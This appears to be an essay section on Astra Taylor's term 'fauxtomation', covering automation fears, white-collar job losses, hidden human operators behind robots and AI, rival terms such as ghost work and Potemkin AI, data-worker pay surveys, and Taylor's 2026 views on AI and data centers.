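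An experiment by Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, comes closer to isolating the fear. In the spring of 2022 they asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Workers in food preparation and serving gave the highest average of any occupation, 47 percent. The researchers then told half the participants an average risk for their occupation, attributing it either to Oxford economists or to people in similar jobs. This figure was higher than some participants' own guesses and lower than others'. In both cases it came from an earlier survey of workers' expectations, not from an assessment of what machines could do.

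Workers who got bad news became more likely to say they would join a union. They also favored higher taxes and a larger universal basic income, but were no more inclined to retrain or change occupation. The greater interest in unions suggests that fear did not simply make workers compliant. However, bad news also made people less likely to want to vote, and intending to join a union is easier than joining one. The researchers did not ask whether anyone would accept lower pay, and a worker who joins a union could still be afraid to ask for a raise.

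Fast-food workers went on strike in 2013 despite the advertisement warning that robots could replace them. Gawker's *At the New York City Fast Food Strike* describes hundreds of people chanting in lower Manhattan on the morning the advertisement appeared. The strikers were the workers least likely to be deterred, and no one counted those who stayed at work because they feared being replaced. But the wage demand did not shrink, and in 2024 California set a fast-food minimum wage $5 above the one the strikers had asked for.

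### The missing office jobs

By 2026 the argument had spread from burger restaurants to offices. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market. The study estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers consider AI a possible cause.

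Other causes are plausible too. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), a summary on its own site, dates the losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022 and attributes them to automation, companies streamlining their operations, and a correction of overhiring during the pandemic. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it could account for more of it now. Hill's *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026) similarly concludes that new research on recent graduates strengthens the case that AI plays a role, but that the correction in technology hiring remains part of the explanation.

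Pay may be a better place to look for Taylor's effect. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people used Anthropic's Claude for the work. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable loss of jobs. The lowest earners fared worst. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead of smaller staffs. The threat of automation could produce that pattern, but so could software that makes a job easier to learn, because more people can then compete for it.

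An employer can benefit from blaming job cuts on AI, because it sounds better to investors than admitting that it hired too many people in 2021. To check whether software really replaced the workers, an outsider would have to trace who does the work now, as with the order at McDonald's. If software has replaced a team, it should have been running before the team left, and the people cut should be those whose tasks it performs. The company should be able to maintain its output without making the remaining staff work longer hours or hiring new contractors abroad. If the company also cuts departments that hardly use the software, or soon advertises the old jobs under new titles, AI was probably an excuse.

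Many cases will fall in between, because a company can automate a third of a team's work, dismiss half the team and leave the remaining workers to do the rest. Hiring freezes are even harder to judge, because outsiders have no dismissed team whose work they could trace. Researchers would need company records showing which vacancies managers withdrew, when, and who or what did the work afterwards.

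## How was the essay received, and does the word still fit?

Taylor's word has spread more widely than her argument. Since 2018, critics, journalists and roboticists have used "fauxtomation" mostly for work done by paid workers whom the customer cannot see. They rarely use it for Taylor's first example, McDonald's customers who enter their own orders.

### From the kiosk to the hidden operator

A notice on the discussion site of e-flux, an art platform, recommended the essay under the heading "The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated". Its author focused mainly on the politics, arguing that capitalists and technologists want people to expect mass automation and that readers should ask who benefits. Other writers were more interested in the hidden worker. In a 2023 interview with the novelist Joanne McNeil for Pioneer Works, Claire Evans credited Taylor with the word and quoted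 a definition that covers only hidden work. McNeil's novel *Wrong Way* is about a "driverless" car with a driver shut in a secret compartment. Evans added that companies excuse such arrangements by calling the workers stopgaps until the technology catches up. *Fauxtomation*, an artwork on the website Research Catalogue, combines pictures of office cubicles with news clippings, including one about technology firms that quietly use people to do the work of bots.

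In 2024 Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, by Brian Contreras, brought the word to a wider public without naming Taylor. It quotes Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, who says that fauxtomation hides human work and inflates the value of the product. One of its examples is X.ai, a scheduling assistant whose human trainers reviewed almost all incoming emails, as Bloomberg reported in 2016. Another is a comedy special in the style of the late George Carlin, supposedly written by an AI, although a person had written the jokes.

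Contreras also mentions that Amazon was replacing the cashier-free system in its American grocery stores with carts that customers use to scan their own shopping. Contreras applies the word only to the reviewers in India, but the carts are also fauxtomation in Taylor's original sense, because customers take over the cashier's scanning.

Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, claim that many advanced robots in use are really fauxtomation. They point to "robot wranglers", who either steer the machines or rush to fix them when they break. The word fits robots that people steer well, but not robots that only need people for repairs, because every machine needs repair and that doesn't make its automation fake.

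For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent over 120 hours in two weeks following sidewalk delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They also interviewed operators, staff at 15 businesses and more than 30 people who shared the streets with the robots. Operators in casual clothes and face masks walked behind the robots and corrected their routes with phones and controllers. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their food, and came out only if somebody struggled. The robots also made extra work for restaurant staff. Motorcycle riders came in to collect orders, but staff had to carry food out to the robots and load it. They split large orders between several robots and watched a separate app, which kept beeping if they were slow to open the lid.

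Cheon and Shin cite Taylor for this hidden work and add a group she did not discuss, pedestrians. People stepped aside while the robots held their course. One robot honked repeatedly at someone handing out leaflets but went silently around a barking dog. The researchers call this "robot privilege" and count the pedestrians' cooperation as part of what makes a delivery possible. That again includes unpaid people in the account, though it is doubtful whether stepping aside is work, since pedestrians also do it for strollers and hand trucks. The robots may also have been more independent than the researchers suggest. A building manager told the researchers he recognized a test day by the young man following the robot, so on other days it presumably went alone.

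Mel Healy read the word in the narrower sense as early as 2017. That meaning probably caught on because a concealed person makes a better story than a customer at a screen. It is also easier to apply, because an investigator only has to find out whether a person is doing the machine's work. But it leaves out Taylor's point about unpaid work, which Moradi, Levy and Cheyre cover with their own term, pseudo-automation.

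### Rival terms

The informatics scholars Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi named this kind of arrangement before Taylor did. In 2014 they proposed "heteromation" for computer systems that leave essential tasks to people, for little or no pay, while the owner takes the profit. Their examples included Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but also people who post on social networks or play online games, so the term covers users who never think of themselves as working. It also applies where there is no deception, as with Facebook, which has never claimed that a machine writes its users' posts.

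Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's term "ghost work" leaves out unpaid customers. But they closely examine how firms hire and pay people task by task and how those people live with it, which Taylor's essay mostly doesn't do.

Jathan Sadowski published "Potemkin AI" in Real Life magazine on August 6, 2018, five days after Taylor's essay. Pendergrast (2022), in *Performing Automation*, explains the term as systems that impress a credulous public with the appearance of AI while workers make them run. "Potemkin AI" fits an alleged investor fraud such as the shopping app Nate better than the other terms do. It does not cover a kiosk, because nobody mistakes a kiosk for an intelligent machine.

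| Term | Paid workers out of sight | Unpaid customers or users | Needs a pretense of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauxtomation | Yes | Yes | Yes, though only weakly at a kiosk |
| Heteromation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ghost work | Yes | No | No |
| Potemkin AI | Yes | No | Yes |

What Taylor's term adds is her claim about the effect on other workers, which is also the hardest part of her idea to test.

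### When the audience plays along

Pendergrast, a writer and artist who has done what she calls robot jobs, thinks "fauxtomation" overstates the fakery involved when people perform as robots. She describes Wilbur the Coyote, a four-foot robot on a tricycle that brought pizza to tables at an arcade in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in the 1990s. A teenage employee behind a one-way mirror steered Wilbur and spoke his lines, adding jokes for friends at the counter. For Pendergrast, this was artificial automation in the way that George Clooney was an artificial doctor on *ER*. The audience happily suspended its disbelief, and the performer enjoyed the role. The robot's shell also gave the worker some privacy from customers and the boss, much as headphones did for the burger-wrapper in Gonzalez's thesis.

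This objection is fair when the audience knows, or could easily guess, that it is watching a show, but other audiences are trying to judge what a machine can do. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) draws on a year inside a robotics lab and visits to technology conferences. At one conference, a speaker asked a humanoid robot for a hug and got one, while an operator out of the audience's sight controlled it with a virtual-reality headset. In a robot race, four engineers worked around one humanoid, two supporting the frame that would catch it if it fell and two steering, but the camera operator kept them out of the picture. People who applauded these robots as autonomous were getting a false idea of the technology.

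Pendergrast herself limits the objection to older kinds of robot work. She describes workers in Medellín, Colombia, who remotely steered food-delivery robots around American college campuses. They had no audience to tease and no mask to hide behind. Software increasingly sets the pace for remote workers like them, and she suspects that employers now want to automate managers more than workers.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

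A bigger difficulty for the word "fauxtomation" is that machines now do much of the work that people used to do behind the scenes. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, describes this change in *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), which also ran in The Straits Times. In the 2010s, companies used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to fill gaps in supposedly automated systems. O'Connor once interviewed an American warehouse worker who earned $5 to $7 an hour there in his spare time, doing tasks such as transcribing audio clips. Amazon announced that it would close the platform to new customers from July 30, 2026. O'Connor says this is because large language models can now do many of these tasks, though she does not quote Amazon giving that reason. One worker complained on Reddit that "we digged our own grave", since much of the work on such platforms had gone into training AI.

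By late 2026, AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task over many steps, wrote and tested software with little supervision. They often finished jobs that would have taken a skilled programmer a day or more. Chatbots served hundreds of millions of people and replied within seconds, which hidden staff typing the answers could not have done.

On crowd-work platforms, workers now often pass off a machine's work as their own, the reverse of fauxtomation. O'Connor reports that people hired for surveys paste in text from ChatGPT or send an AI agent to do the whole job. Prolific, a company that sells "real human data", has tried to catch the agents by tracking cursor movements, which are more erratic in people. It has also tried asking questions that an agent could probably answer but a person should not be able to. O'Connor concludes that the era of humans pretending to be machines is over.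 That goes too far, given the operators hiding from customers in Seoul and the one controlling the robot's hug.

### Where the human work went

People still do a great deal of work for AI companies, but the work has changed. O'Connor found that Mercor, an AI training company, was offering $80 to $120 an hour for "journalism evaluators" and "finance evaluators". The finance evaluators check documents, spreadsheets and slides for errors and grade AI output. In India, factory workers wear cameras on their heads to supply training data for physical tasks. Vora and Atanasoski describe how Tesla has hired people to wear motion-capture suits and repeat for hours the gestures its robots are supposed to learn. Gray and Suri had expected something like this, arguing that each advance in AI ends some kinds of human task and creates others, so the last stretch before full automation keeps moving.

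Much of this work pays far less than Mercor's advertisements offer. The Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, the wage fast-food strikers demanded in 2013. With a median of 29 paid hours a week, that comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer.

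The hourly wage also leaves out time spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns less than $12 an hour overall.

A union that wants to organize these workers has reason to stress bad conditions, and the 160 people surveyed may not be typical. Mercor's advertised rates can make the work look better paid than it is, because they don't show how many hours a person gets. Even so, the advertised expert rate is five to eight times the survey median, so no single figure describes "the humans behind AI". In the survey, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their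 own. The decline of Mechanical Turk suggests some of them are right.

### Does training count?

If people labeled, graded and corrected the material a model learned from, its answers depend on their work. Writers disagree about whether that makes the answers fauxtomation. *Fauxtomation*, a reading note on the website A Working Library, applies the word to software that recognizes dogs and cars in photos, because thousands of badly paid people did the tedious work behind it. In her Pioneer Works interview, Evans applies it to people who listened to recordings from the voice assistants Siri and Alexa to help improve them. Riek and Irani are more careful, writing that some AI is fauxtomation, while most AI needs people to label training data and supervise results.

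One way to tell fauxtomation from real automation is to ask what would happen if the workers stopped. Robots steered by remote drivers would stop at once if the drivers walked out, but if everyone who had labeled pictures of dogs quit, the finished software would still recognize a dog. The drivers are doing the advertised task, whereas the labelers helped build a tool that does it. A power loom also exists because of engineers and the weavers whose movements it copied, yet it really weaves. If past work counted, nearly every machine would be fauxtomation, and the word would no longer separate false automation from real.

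The broader use of "fauxtomation" still has some merit. In *The Automation Charade*, Taylor worried that people who believe the hype fail to value the work of others and overestimate how smart machines are. A company can cause both by boasting about its model and never mentioning the graders. Training also continues after a product goes on sale, so if the graders went on strike, users might notice nothing this month but find next year's model worse.

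"Hidden work" and "ghost work" are both good descriptions of what the graders do. "Fauxtomation" is more useful for work that people do while the customer is being served, such as checking the bill of a shopper who has just left an Amazon store. By that standard, an ordinary chatbot answer in late 2026 is automation, even if the company hides how much human work went into the model.

### Taylor on AI in 2026

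Taylor now talks about AI mainly as a threat to democracy and to workers' power. In a June 2026 interview published by The New Republic, she says OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build a "human worker replacement engine". She tells listeners to believe technology executives who say they want to replace workers, but doubts their computers are as good as the executives think.

She had the same doubt in 2018, but her emphasis has changed. In the essay, she treated predictions of replacement largely as a story that keeps workers compliant, while in the interview she treats replacement as a plan that the public should stop. The two positions are compatible, since a company can exaggerate what its machines do today and still intend to do without its workers. She does not mention fauxtomation in the interview, so she neither defends nor withdraws her earlier argument.

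She has moved further on ownership. In 2018 she wanted the left to demand collective ownership of the robots. When her interviewer, Perry Bacon, raised Senator Bernie Sanders's idea of a sovereign wealth fund for AI, she said she did not want Americans to own "a piece of a toxic asset", because the profits depend on displacing workers and burning fossil fuels. She may still favor control over what the machines do, which is different from owning shares. But her proposals in the interview are labor and environmental protections, a strong welfare state and better public services. She argues that people will be less likely to want an AI doctor if they have better health care.

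Much of her recent activism concerns data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. She wrote about the campaign against them for The Guardian with Saul Levin, an environmental organizer, and then discussed it on Democracy Now! in June. In that interview, she objected to real automation, complaining that a billion-dollar data center may bring only 30 or 100 permanent jobs and that one company was offering robot dogs to replace the security guards.

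Taylor and Naomi Klein published *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World* on September 15, 2026. Kirkus Reviews called it an "astute, original-minded analysis" of apocalyptic thinking in technology, politics and religion. Taylor and Klein describe an alliance of religious fundamentalists, ethnonationalists and "tech accelerationists", some of whom welcome the prospect of a superintelligence taking over. In an interview for The Real News Network, *They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them* (Alvarez, 2026), Taylor lists generative AI, climate change and extreme wealth among the new conditions feeding this politics.

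The book extends her earlier idea of the myth of human obsolescence. In 2018 workers were being told that they were superfluous, and now human beings in general are. Taylor still objects to treating such a future as inevitable. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), she says that the revolt against data centers shows people breaking free of one supposedly inevitable future. But she also describes the struggle there as "life versus the machines", which conflicts with her earlier advice to blame capitalists rather than robots.
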